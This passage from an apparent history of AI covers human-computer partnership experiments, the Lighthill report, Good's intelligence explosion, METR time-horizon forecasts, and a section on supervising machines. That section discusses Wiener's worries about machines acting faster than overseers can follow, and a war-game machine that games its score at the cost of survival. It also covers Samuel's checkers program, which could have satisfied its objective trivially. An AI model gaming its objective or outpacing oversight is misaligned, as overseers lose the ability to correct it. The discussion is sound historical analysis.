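Dreyfus based his version of the human-computer combination on his account of expertise. The person would see what mattered, and the computer would calculate quickly and accurately. A chess player who zeroed in on an interesting part of the board and could then ask a machine to count out the alternatives "would be a formidable opponent". In other problems, such as allocating jobs in a machine shop, a person would work out the structure and the plan, and the machine would fill in the details. Dreyfus even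 thought the machine could help with pattern recognition, since it could find certain complex patterns that people overlook because other features stand out to them.

Like Licklider, Dreyfus saw this partnership as a short-term plan. He thought it would serve until someone built a machine that was not digital. The two men disagreed about what kind of machine would end the partnership, but neither argued that it would always need people. Dreyfus also quoted a colleague's remark that man and computer together can do "things that neither of them can do alone", which is a higher standard than the computer helping the person.

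### Twelve programmers and a two-hour wait

Researchers could soon test one part of Licklider's plan. By the mid-1960s several laboratories had time-sharing systems, which let programmers type at a terminal and get an answer almost at once. Elsewhere, programmers handed in their programs and came back later for the results. Supporters of time-sharing said it saved programmers' time, while critics thought it made them lazy and careless.

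Sackman, Erikson and Grant (1966), in *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programing Performance*, tested this at the System Development Corporation in California. The Defense Department office that paid for the work had earlier had Licklider as its director. Twelve programmers with an average of seven years' experience each wrote two programs. One had to interpret algebraic equations, and the other had to find the only path through a maze of 20 by 20 cells. Each programmer removed the errors from one program online, at a terminal, and from the other offline. In the offline condition, he gave a member of staff written instructions for each run and waited two hours for the output. The averages were:

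| Task | Hours online | Hours offline | Computer seconds online | Computer seconds offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 34.5 | 50.2 | 1,266 | 907 |
| Maze | 4.0 | 12.3 | 229 | 191 |

Programmers finished sooner online but used more of the computer's time, which was then expensive. With only twelve people, the difference in hours could have been due to chance. The difference became statistically significant, at the 0.025 level, when the researchers transformed the scores and allowed for each person's skill at writing code. Programmers differed from each other much more than online work differed from offline work. The slowest programmer took 170 hours to correct the algebra program and the fastest took 6.

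The offline programmers' hours included the time they spent waiting. They took 15.7 hours longer than the online programmers on the algebra task, equal to about eight two-hour waits, and 8.3 hours longer on the maze, equal to about four. The experiment may therefore have shown little more than the time added by waiting. In *A Critique of "An Exploratory Investigation of Programmer Performance"*, Butler Lampson complained that an earlier report of the experiment did not address what the numbers meant.

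Sackman, Erikson and Grant raised the same difficulty themselves when they published both their studies in 1968. Their second study, with nine trainees, offers a partial answer. Trainees who could interact with the computer freely saved considerably more time than they would have spent waiting for a terminal. The researchers suggested that a programmer who has been interrupted must "warm up" and recall the problem in detail. This supports Licklider's belief in close coupling, though the sample was small. Neither study compared the combination with a person or a computer working alone, which would have made no sense when the task was to get programs to run.

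### Chess players with computers

In June 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played six games against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with both players using computers. Kasparov called this "advanced chess". A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers, but the León match ended 3–3. Kasparov concluded that the machine had cancelled his advantage in calculation.

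Dreyfus's account implies that the player with better intuition should win when both players can leave the calculation to a machine. Kasparov was the stronger player but only drew the match. Six games are too few to show whether Dreyfus was right, and because both players had the same computer help, the match did not compare a person using a computer with a computer alone.

In 2005, the website Playchess held a tournament open to any mixture of people and computers. Several grandmasters entered with powerful machines, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary computers. They had practised running several chess programs at once and knew which to trust in which kind of position. Garry Kasparov wrote in his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* that a weak player with a machine and a better process had proved superior to a strong computer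 alone and, more remarkably, to a strong player with a machine and an inferior process.

The result fits Engelbart's view that method and training matter as much as equipment. It fits Dreyfus's picture less well, because the winners did not contribute a master's ability to read the board. But this was a single tournament, and the amateurs may have been lucky. Sebastian Krakowski and colleagues later compared conventional, combined and computer-only tournaments in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (2023). They found that ordinary playing strength did not explain who did well with a chess program, and that playing with one took a different skill.

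It is doubtful whether people still add anything to the best chess programs. The writer Kevin Kelly reported that in a 2014 tournament, teams of people and computers won 53 games and computers playing alone won 42. The teams won more games, but the totals are hard to interpret without knowing how many games each side played. Chess programs have also improved greatly since then. In correspondence chess, the international federation's rules let players consult programs for days over a move, and the great majority of games in recent world championship finals have been draws. With so few decisive games, any human contribution would be hard to detect, though the draws don't prove that there is none.

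### Beating the person and beating the better partner

Suppose a doctor and a program each diagnose the same 100 patients, with these results:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Program right** | 56 | 24 |
| **Program wrong** | 14 | 6 |

The doctor alone is right about 70 patients and the program about 80. Both are right about 56 patients, and exactly one is right about 38. The doctor sees the program's answers and makes the final decision. He keeps the answer when both are right and stays wrong when both are wrong. If he does no better than a coin toss when only one is right, he gets 19 of those 38 patients right, and the combination is right about 56 + 19 = 75.

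The hospital could truthfully announce that the program had improved its doctor's diagnoses from 70 to 75. But the program alone would have got 80. To beat it, the doctor has to choose correctly for more than 24 of the 38 patients, or 63%. In general, if p is the share of these disputed cases in which he chooses correctly,

joint result = both right + p × (only doctor right + only program right)

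If he always chose correctly, the combination would be right about 94 patients.

The result also depends on whether the partners make different mistakes. Suppose the doctor and the program are still right about 70 and 80 patients, but both are right about 68, only the doctor about 2, and only the program about 12. Perfect choices between their answers would raise the joint result to just 82, and the doctor would have to choose correctly for 13 of the 14 disputed patients to beat the program. So a combination outperforms its better member only if the partners' errors differ and somebody can tell often enough which answer to trust. Meehl's argument about the broken leg is the same calculation for a clinician who wants to overrule a formula.

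### A hundred experiments

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT published *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, which pools 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, an AI system and the two together did on the same task. The researchers expressed the experiments' 370 results as effect sizes.

The combinations did better than people alone by 0.64, a fairly large gain, but worse than the better of the two partners working alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On average, then, the AI helped the people, but giving the whole task to the better partner would have produced a better result.

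When people alone did better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, beating the people by 0.46. When the AI did better, adding a person reduced its performance by 0.54. In one experiment, people identified birds in photographs correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, hardly better than guessing, while the AI was right 73% of the time and the combination 69%. Someone who knows birds can often see that the AI has made a mistake, but someone who can't recognise a fake review has no good way to decide when to overrule it.

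The results also varied by task. In decision tasks, where people chose among given options, the combinations scored 0.27 lower than the better partner alone, while in creation tasks, such as writing a text or making a picture, they scored 0.19 higher. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone suggest that the partners can divide a creation task, with the person supplying the idea and the machine producing the routine text. In the decision experiments, the AI usually proposed an answer to the whole question and the person accepted or changed it. Licklider had imagined something closer to the divided work of a creation task.

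The result for creation tasks is uncertain. Only 34 of the 370 results came from such tasks, and the gain could have been zero, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Most of the experiments predate the wide use of large language models, and those researchers chose to run may not resemble ordinary work.

### Doctors with a language model

Ethan Goh and colleagues tested a language model with 50 American doctors in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six written cases. A randomly chosen half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference works, and the rest had only the reference works. Graders who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps.

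Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases.

This happened partly because the doctors failed to use good advice. Some apparently asked the model short questions, as they would a search engine, instead of pasting in the entire case. Others held on to their own diagnosis when the model disagreed. But the comparison also favoured the model, because the researchers had written its instructions carefully, while the doctors had received no training in using it and so had what Engelbart called the artifact without the methodology.

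Later studies changed how clinicians worked with the model. In a 2025 trial with 70 clinicians, Selin Everett and colleagues had the clinician and the model diagnose each case separately, after which the model summarized where they agreed and differed. Clinicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 85%, those who gave their own opinion first scored 82%, and those with only ordinary references scored 75%. Clinicians using the model gained much of the benefit that Goh's doctors had missed. The model alone scored 90%, so the trial still gave no sign that the clinicians improved on it.

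### Software developers who thought they were faster

In 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, returned to the question Sackman had asked about programmers. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Joel Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of about five years. The developers listed 246 tasks, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI tools.

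The developers took 19% longer to finish jobs with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after finishing they still believed it had saved them 20%. They knew their own code extremely well, so they had less to gain from AI than a newcomer would, and they spent time correcting faults they were well placed to see in its code. The trial is strong evidence that people can misjudge how much a machine helps them, but weaker evidence about AI's effect on programming in general.

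METR ran a second trial with newer tools and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, though both estimates were compatible with no change. METR suspected that the real saving was larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do certain jobs without AI and kept those jobs out of the experiment, which removed the cases in which AI helped most. METR decided to redesign the study.

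Both trials compared people who had AI with people who didn't, so they don't show whether a developer with AI did better than the AI would have done alone. In early 2025, AI systems could seldom have finished such jobs alone. As they finish more of them, researchers will need to test the AI alone as a third condition, or they will mistake improvements in the AI for benefits of combining it with a person.

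### Trials published in 2026

The largest of the recent trials, MASAI in Sweden, divided the work before anyone had to settle a disagreement. More than 105,000 women had a mammogram, an X-ray used to look for breast cancer. For half of them, two radiologists read the mammogram, as is normal in Europe. For the others, an AI program first estimated the risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, with the program marking suspicious areas. An earlier report from the trial found that this reduced the radiologists' readings by 44%.

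*The Lancet* published the main result in January 2026. Doctors found cancers between screenings in 1.55 of every 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, which met the researchers' goal of showing that the AI group would do no worse. Screening detected 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, with the same rate of false alarms. This is a gain over people alone, on real patients. The trial had no group in which the program decided by itself, and few women would have agreed to join one. The trial therefore cannot show whether the radiologists added anything to the program.

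Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of ten medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some participants could consult a language model, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home. Their paper, *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (2026), reports that the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full description directly. Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than participants without them.

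In the conversations, users often left out facts that mattered, as patients do, and the models didn't always ask for them. Even so, a model mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of the conversations, usually along with other possibilities, and many users picked the wrong one or none. The models dated from 2024, and a newer one might ask better questions, but a better model can't by itself give someone the knowledge to choose between two diagnoses.

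### Different mistakes, and someone to judge them

Nikolas Zöller and colleagues avoided that choice in *Human-AI Collectives Most Accurately Diagnose Clinical Vignettes* (2025) by using a weighted vote, so nobody had to decide whom to believe. They took over 40,000 diagnoses that doctors had already made for 2,133 written cases, added the answers of five language models, and combined the ranked lists. Groups that contained both doctors and models were more accurate than groups of either alone, because doctors often had the right diagnosis when the models missed it. The method is consistent with Dawes's view that people should supply the opinions and a formula should combine them. However, a vote needs several independent opinions, which a patient in a village surgery seldom gets, and it works less well for writing an essay or designing a building than for ranking diseases.

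People who have to judge a machine's work need to know the subject, and relying on the machine may prevent them from learning it. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete a task with a software library they had never used. Those with an AI assistant finished only slightly sooner, and the difference could have been due to chance. On a quiz about the library afterwards, they averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who had worked without one. The gap was especially large on questions about finding errors.

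Programmers who asked the assistant to explain its code, or who asked it only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves, scored much better than those who handed over the task. The experiment lasted about an hour and measured what people learned, so it can't show how they would work after a year with such an assistant.

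## Whether an upper limit can be set in advance

Experiments on people working with computers test the programs of their day and don't show how good later programs could become. In the early 1960s, Paul Armer of RAND thought that researchers could carry on without settling this question. He pictured intelligence as a continuum, with machines near the bottom and people well above them. He wrote that there might be an upper bound that machines could never pass, but that there was "no evidence that it is located close" to the machines of the time. Dreyfus quoted this near the end of his 1965 paper and answered that "the boundary is near".

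He had been less sure twenty pages earlier, where he wrote that the boundary "may be near" and that only experiment could show how much progress faster machines and clever heuristics would bring. On the next page he claimed that a boundary exists "near or far off", but granted that nobody could set a limit on how closely clever heuristics might approximate human processing. His arguments about regress and circularity, if they work, support the claim that a boundary exists but don't establish where it is.

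Dreyfus relied on the field's recent record to show that the limit was near. In October 1960 the chess program by Newell, Shaw and Simon lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. The same year Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they did not. However, researchers stalled for five years would have the same record whether they had reached a limit or an obstacle they would later overcome.

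Dreyfus's comparison with alchemy has the same weakness. Alchemists could never have turned lead into gold with their own methods, but as Dreyfus himself noted, physicists eventually did it by working on the atomic nucleus.

Armer's position was not much stronger, since a lack of evidence for a nearby boundary does not show that the boundary is far away. To make progress, he suggested naming a clearly defined task that only people could do at the time and seeing whether machines came to do it. Dreyfus replied that his non-formal area was full of such tasks and that no digital computer would manage them. If a machine does the task, the boundary must lie beyond that task. If machines keep failing, the case for a boundary grows stronger only if researchers have tried many different methods on much larger computers and every method has stopped at about the same level. In 1965 they had tried a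 few methods on very small computers.

### Lighthill's three categories

Eight years later the Science Research Council published an official attempt to say how far AI could go. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) explains that the council had helped to fund the AI department at Edinburgh and was worried that British research was not delivering what researchers had promised. It chose James Lighthill because, as an outsider, he should be unbiased. Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, attributes the review to a falling-out among senior staff at Edinburgh, which the council had heard about. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, adds that the council steered the supposedly independent report at the start.

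Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the result a "highly personal view". He sorted the research by its purpose:

- Category A was advanced automation, meaning machines that replace people in particular jobs, such as reading printed characters or working out the structure of a chemical.
- Category C was the use of computers to study the central nervous system, including models of memory and vision.
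- Category B was a bridge between the other two, and also stood for "building robots". A robot in his sense mimics human abilities without doing a useful job. He included programs that play chess or stack imaginary blocks.

Lighthill found respectable progress in automation and brain models, though less than people had hoped for, and very little in the bridge between them. Without the bridge, he saw no reason to treat AI as one field. He expected it to split over the next 25 years, with automation joining engineering and the brain models joining psychology and neurobiology. Agar finds it ironic that Donald Michie, the founder of AI at Edinburgh and one of the people the report hurt most, had drawn a very similar map for the council in the 1960s. It showed two areas of research and a bridge between them marked with a question mark.

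Lighthill refused to speculate about anything after 2000, so the limit he set applied only to the twentieth century. He reported that people who studied the subject generally thought it unrealistic to expect a general system that could learn or organise itself using a large store of knowledge before the century ended. Other scientists had written to him in 1972 predicting an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and machines more intelligent than people by 2000.

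### What a combinatorial explosion limits

Lighthill singled out one general cause for the disappointments, the combinatorial explosion. He gave no figures, but a small count illustrates his point. Suppose a program holds 100 facts and reasons by combining two of them at a time. It has 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs to choose from. If a proof takes five such steps, and we ignore the new facts that each step adds, the number of possible sequences is

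4,950⁵ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁸

A computer that tried a million sequences a second would need about 94,000 years for 100 facts. With 1,000 facts, there are 499,500 pairs and about 3 × 10²⁸ sequences, so ten times as many facts require ten billion times as much work. A computer a thousand times faster would cut the time for 100 facts to 94 years, but adding one step to the proof would multiply the work by 4,950, more than cancelling the gain.

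The count assumes that the program has no information about which pairs are worth trying. If it could narrow them to ten at each step, it could try all 100,000 five-step sequences in a tenth of a second, and all ten-step sequences in less than three hours. The explosion therefore limits unguided search. Lighthill knew this, and argued that the guidance always came from people. In chess, he wrote, programmers supplied the knowledge used to score positions, while the computer offered "speed, reliability and biddability".

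Lighthill's limit rested on the claim that machines could not find their own guidance, and his only evidence was their record so far. Samuel's checkers program had already learned some of its weights, although people had chosen the features it evaluated. AlphaZero later learned which moves were worth examining by playing against itself.

The most awkward case for Lighthill was a program by Terry Winograd of MIT, which conversed in English about blocks on an imaginary table. It stacked the blocks on command and queried ambiguous commands. Lighthill admired the work so much that he added a postscript about it. But a large computer could only just keep up a slow conversation about blocks, and he thought any attempt to extend the method to a much wider subject would be "opposed violently by the combinatorial explosion". He was right about Winograd's method, but large language models now converse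 about almost anything using a different one.

### McCarthy's reply and the effect on funding

McCarthy's main objection in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* is that the three categories leave out what AI researchers were trying to do, which was to study problem solving apart from any application and from the way brains do it. He wrote that chess seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. He also wrote that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and used heuristics to reduce it, though some people had been "briefly over-optimistic" about general heuristics.

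Lighthill had cited automatic aircraft landing, with a failure rate below one in ten million, as a success for conventional engineering. McCarthy replied that such a system had radio signals to follow and a clear, straight runway. He argued that a machine would need AI if it had to find a dirt strip by sight, tell it from a road and avoid cows.

McCarthy acknowledged that the inventors of general schemes such as GPS had published predictions that failed, and he wished they would state their hopes more cautiously. He thought AI had made faster solid progress than most social sciences and slower progress than many physical ones. But he could not see how to set a date by which AI would count as a disappointment if chess programs had not reached master level. This position is honest, but it gives outsiders no way to tell a hard problem from a hopeless one, and a research council still has to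 decide what to fund this year.

Lighthill also judged some of the work too harshly. He saw negligible hope that attempts to coordinate a mechanical hand and eye would approach human ability, and he wrote that all the main centres reported disenchantment. By 1973, according to Howe, Edinburgh's robot Freddy II could assemble objects from a heap of parts.

Howe blames the report for a decade-long "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and, to a lesser extent, American ones. Edinburgh reorganised its AI work in 1974 and gave Michie a separate unit. Funding returned in 1983 with the government's Alvey Programme, and the department's academic staff grew from 4 to 15. Agar writes more cautiously that people have held Lighthill's criticisms to be a major cause of the slowdown. The quarrels at Edinburgh would have done some damage anyway.

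In 1982 Lighthill claimed that his report had helped Edinburgh by letting the university sideline Michie, and in 1986 he told an interviewer that AI had developed "very much as I forecast". British research is a poor test of that claim, because his forecast had influenced who got funding. American research is a better test, and there too specialised programs such as MYCIN did better than general ones through the 1970s.

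### Ashby's amplifier

While critics looked for limits on machines, the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby argued that people could use machines to exceed their own limits. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), he started from the idea that solving a problem consists largely of selecting the right item from a set of possibilities. He thought a machine could amplify a person's power to select, much as an engine lets a person move loads far beyond their own strength.

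Picking one item out of a million takes about twenty yes-or-no decisions, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Suppose an engineer wants the best of a million possible circuits. She could never examine them all, but she can choose a suitable test from a list of about a thousand, which takes ten decisions. A machine then builds the circuits one after another and applies her test. Her ten decisions have led to a selection that would otherwise take twenty. The difference comes from the trials, which provide information she didn't have to supply.

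Selecting in stages shortens a search even more. A lock with six dials of ten digits has a million combinations, so a thief who can only test whole combinations needs half a million tries on average. If each dial clicks at the right digit, he needs at most 6 × 10 = 60 tries, because recognising each partial success lets him search the dials one at a time, and the tries for each dial are added rather than multiplied.

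Ashby's argument therefore works only if somebody can recognise a good answer, or a good part of one, more easily than produce it. The test also has to be very accurate. If one circuit in a million is good and the test wrongly passes one bad circuit in a thousand, about a thousand bad circuits will pass for every good one. Mathematicians can check a formal proof almost without error, so the amplifier suits them well. It would help Simon's executive less in drafting a sick-leave policy, because there is no agreed test for a good one.

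Ashby's review of an anthology of AI papers illustrates the difficulty. He praised Gelernter's geometry program for a proof that "the greatest mathematicians of 2000 years have failed to notice". The program had correctly proved that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, but Ashby was wrong about the proof's importance. Dreyfus found the same proof attributed to Pappus, who lived around AD 300.

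### Good's machine that designs machines

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued that the designers' ability need not set a limit either. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that people would build the first such machine before 2000. Lighthill listed Good among the people he had consulted, but evidently did not agree with him.

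The argument needs the improvements to keep up their size. Suppose the first machine raises design ability by 10 points on some scale, and every later improvement is half as large as the one before. The total is then

10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + ...

which goes on growing for ever and never reaches more than 20. If each improvement is as large as the last, the total has no limit. Good had no evidence for either pattern. Better designs also have to exist, and a machine may have to wait for a factory or an experiment before it can find out whether a design is better, however quickly it thinks.

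The argument is a reply to anyone who accepts that people could build a machine cleverer than themselves but thinks that the next machine could not be cleverer still. It does not answer Dreyfus, who denied that a digital computer could ever reach the argument's starting point.

### Limits on the machine and on the pair

Even if Dreyfus's table had been right about every task that digital computers cannot do, it would not have set a limit on what a person working with one could do. If a machine can never do the seventh step of a ten-step job, it cannot finish the job alone, but a person who does that step can finish it with the machine's help. Appel and Haken split the work on the four-colour theorem between themselves and a computer in roughly this way.

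But the person can then become the limit. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that if part of a job cannot go any faster, it restricts the speed of the whole. If a person has to do a share h of the work and a machine does the rest s times faster than before, then

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

In Licklider's record of his working day, about 15% of the time went to actual thinking. With h = 0.15, a machine ten times faster makes him 4.3 times as productive, and one a thousand times faster makes him 6.6 times as productive. No machine can make him more than about 6.7 times as productive while he keeps the same share of the work.

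A person's mistakes also limit what a combination can achieve. If the machine's answer is always right but a person must approve it, and he rejects one right answer in twenty, the pair is right at most 95% of the time. That figure can rise if the answers are made easier to check or if he has to approve fewer of them. Someone who claims that a combination has no upper limit must therefore expect the person's share of the work to keep shrinking, or the person to keep getting better at it.

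### Failed promises and failed ceilings

Gelernter predicted that computers would produce new theorems in number theory. To encourage his readers, he recalled that three years earlier most people had thought his geometry program would not exist by the time he was writing, and he took their error as a reason to trust his new prediction. That prediction failed, and Dreyfus used the failure as evidence of an upper limit on what machines can do. Neither inference is sound, because a missed deadline shows only that somebody misjudged the time needed, and being wrong about one limit does not rule out a higher limit.

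| Claim | Kind | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No geometry program by 1960 (the general opinion, according to Gelernter) | Ceiling | Wrong by 1959 |
| Interesting new theorems in number theory by 1963 (Gelernter) | Promise | Missed |
| A program that beats David Levy at chess by 1978 (McCarthy's bet) | Promise | Missed |
| Machines more intelligent than people by 2000 (Lighthill's correspondents) | Promise | Missed |
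| No general learning system on a large store of knowledge before 2001 (the view Lighthill reported) | Ceiling | Held |
| Reading handwriting is "completely out of reach" (Lighthill) | Ceiling | Wrong by the 1990s, when banks used neural networks to read cheques |
| No unaided machine as good as a qualified translator (Bar-Hillel) | Ceiling | Wrong for some languages by 2025 |

Levy, a Scottish chess champion, bet in 1968 that no program would beat him within ten years. McCarthy, who bet against him, told his readers that he stood to lose £250, and he lost it. A later program beat Levy in 1989, so programs could reach that level of skill, but they did so eleven years after the bet's deadline.

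A table like this one is bound to make both sides look bad. A promise with a deadline can fail as soon as the deadline passes, but a limit with no date can never be confirmed, because a machine may always exceed it later. The one limit that held could be confirmed only because it had a date. Weizenbaum avoided the problem by refusing to set a limit on a computer's intelligence.

Chauvet saw early success, philosophical criticism and stagnation recurring almost exactly every thirty years, in 1958, 1988 and 2018, but he misdates Dreyfus's 1965 paper to 1958. With the correct date, the first interval is 23 years. The criticism of 2018 was also a poor guide to what followed, because the systems that now translate and write programs came after it.

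### Forecasts since 2023

METR, which ran the trials with software developers, also has a measure that Armer might have liked. It gives AI systems tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also done. A system's time horizon is the time people take on tasks that the system completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. The time horizon therefore doubled almost six times in 29 months. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent systems by up to 20% but hardly changed the trend.

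The measure has since reached a limit of its own. METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", and warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. To find the task length at which a system fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that are long enough for the system to fail. If the graph levels off at 16 hours, the cause may be only a lack of longer tasks.

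Extending the trend is no safer, because estimates of its rate differ. In METR's January table, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, while later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time nearer four months. Starting from 16 hours, a year of growth gives about 274 hours at the faster rate and 128 at the slower one, or roughly seven working weeks against three. Both figures hold only if the gains don't shrink, which Good also assumed. Even then, the system would succeed at tasks of that length only half the time, so somebody would still have to check its work.

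*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that recent test results suggest its median AI expert is substantially underestimating progress. In another survey that spring, the institute's experts gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives this century. The definition was demanding, since a system had to outperform nine in ten professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. Experts who underestimated test scores may still be right about 2050, because a system can do well on tests long before it can do all of those jobs.

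Some forecasters expect progress to slow, including the philosopher Toby Ord, who expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+" in a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argues that much of the recent progress came from using more computing power, both to train models and to let them work longer on each answer, and that companies cannot keep increasing it at the same rate. If each step of progress needs ten times as much computing power as the last, the third step from now would need a thousand times as much as the latest one. That would slow progress without setting an upper limit, and a more efficient method would reduce the computing power needed, as better guidance does in a search.

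Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, makes a claim more like Dreyfus's. He told the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026 that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, and he has long argued that a machine must learn how the physical world behaves from more than text. He doesn't rule out other designs and is researching one himself. His claim would be easier to test if he followed Armer's suggestion and named a task that a language model will still be unable to do in five years.

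## Whether people can foresee and supervise what the machine does

A very capable machine could still be safe to use if people could predict what it would do or stop it in time. In 1960 many people thought they could do both, because a computer only follows its program. They could cite Ada Lovelace, the English mathematician who in 1843 published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. *The Thinking Computer* (Raphael, 1977) quotes her as saying that the engine could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform" and had no pretensions to originate anything.

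### What follows from following orders

Lovelace was right in one sense, because a program and its input together determine every step a computer takes unless a part fails. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, similarly wrote in *Fortune* that a computer's conclusions are logical consequences of its data and program.

But this doesn't tell anyone what the conclusions will be. Consider a program that halves a whole number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. It takes 10 steps starting from 26, but 111 steps starting from 27, climbing as high as 9,232 along the way. The programmer ordered every step, but could only find out how many there would be by working through them or letting the computer do it. Mathematicians still haven't proved that the program stops for every starting number.

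Turing answered Lovelace in 1950 by saying that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not calculated enough to know what to expect. Raphael accepted that her remark was literally true but saw it as a challenge to programmers to work out how to order a machine to learn. A programmer who succeeds has specified how the machine learns, but its later behavior also depends on what happens to it. An article in Creative Computing (1977) therefore rejected the conclusion that a programmer "can accurately predict the behavior of his program".

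### The exchange in *Science*

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) granted that people may be able to understand any machine they build "sooner or later". But he worried that they may understand what a machine did only after it has finished, because it works faster than they can follow.

He treated control as a matter of feedback. A driver who sees a wall too late hits it, even with good brakes. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles but cannot stand, because he has lost the sense of where his limbs are. Likewise, an off switch doesn't help people who don't yet know they need it.

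Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Suppose the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day and sells 4,000. If the owner first checks after 180 days, he has 1,080,000 unsold bottles, but if he checks every week, at most 42,000 pile up before he can stop production. If a faster machine made the surplus grow ten times as fast, he would have to check ten times as often to keep it to the same limit.

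Wiener also worried that people may give a machine the wrong purpose. He recalled the story of the monkey's paw, in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Wiener thought learning machines might one day decide when to fire weapons. They could not learn from real nuclear wars, so they would have to practise on war games, and a machine might learn to win on points at the cost of national survival. He wanted people to be sure that they had given the machine the purpose they really desired and not "a colorful imitation of it".

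Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He said its apparent intentions are either those the programmer specified in advance or subsidiary ones it derives from them by the programmer's rules. He argued that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes his claim, introduced with the words "Wiener, to the contrary", that nothing comes out of a machine unless someone put it in.

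Samuel's reply would have been a good answer to the fear that computers would develop wishes of their own, but the bottle factory and war game examples do not require a machine with a will. In comments prepared for a mathematician who had sent him one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) quoted Wiener's 1952 statement that the danger came from "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not from an independent will. He thought this was still valid, and accused the later Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession" with automation. Samuel's misunderstanding was partly excusable, because Wiener's 1960 article also compared intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who came to dominate their Roman masters.

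### The checkers program as a test

Both men knew Samuel's checkers program, which learned to beat him by adjusting the weights in its scoring formula. Wiener thought such programs had escaped the "completely effective control" of their makers.

He was right that Samuel could not foresee how the program would play. Samuel gave the program a list of 38 board features, and it chose 16 to use at a time and set their weights itself. In the first 28 games of one test, at least 20 different features had the largest weight at some point. Two of them later regained the largest weight with their signs reversed, so the program now counted as a disadvantage what it had earlier counted as an advantage. Samuel called the learning "quite erratic".

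Samuel, however, chose the program's aim by fixing the value of having more pieces than the opponent, which the program could not change. A footnote in his paper explains why this mattered. The program adjusted its weights so that its score for the present position would match the score it obtained by looking ahead. Without the fixed piece advantage, it could have achieved a perfect match by scoring something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board, and learned nothing about checkers. Samuel had therefore encountered, and solved for checkers, the problem Wiener illustrated with the monkey's paw, that a machine can carry out an instruction without giving people what they wanted.

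He could also supervise the program well. It took about 30 seconds per move and regularly printed its 12 leading features with the figures used to set their weights. If the learning went wrong, he could restore earlier settings. When he found that bad play by an opponent misled the program, he changed the learning method before the next series of games. The only harm in the meantime was lost games of checkers. Someone supervising a faster machine that had more weights than anyone could read, and whose mistakes did serious harm, would not have these advantages.

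### Rules for dividing decisions

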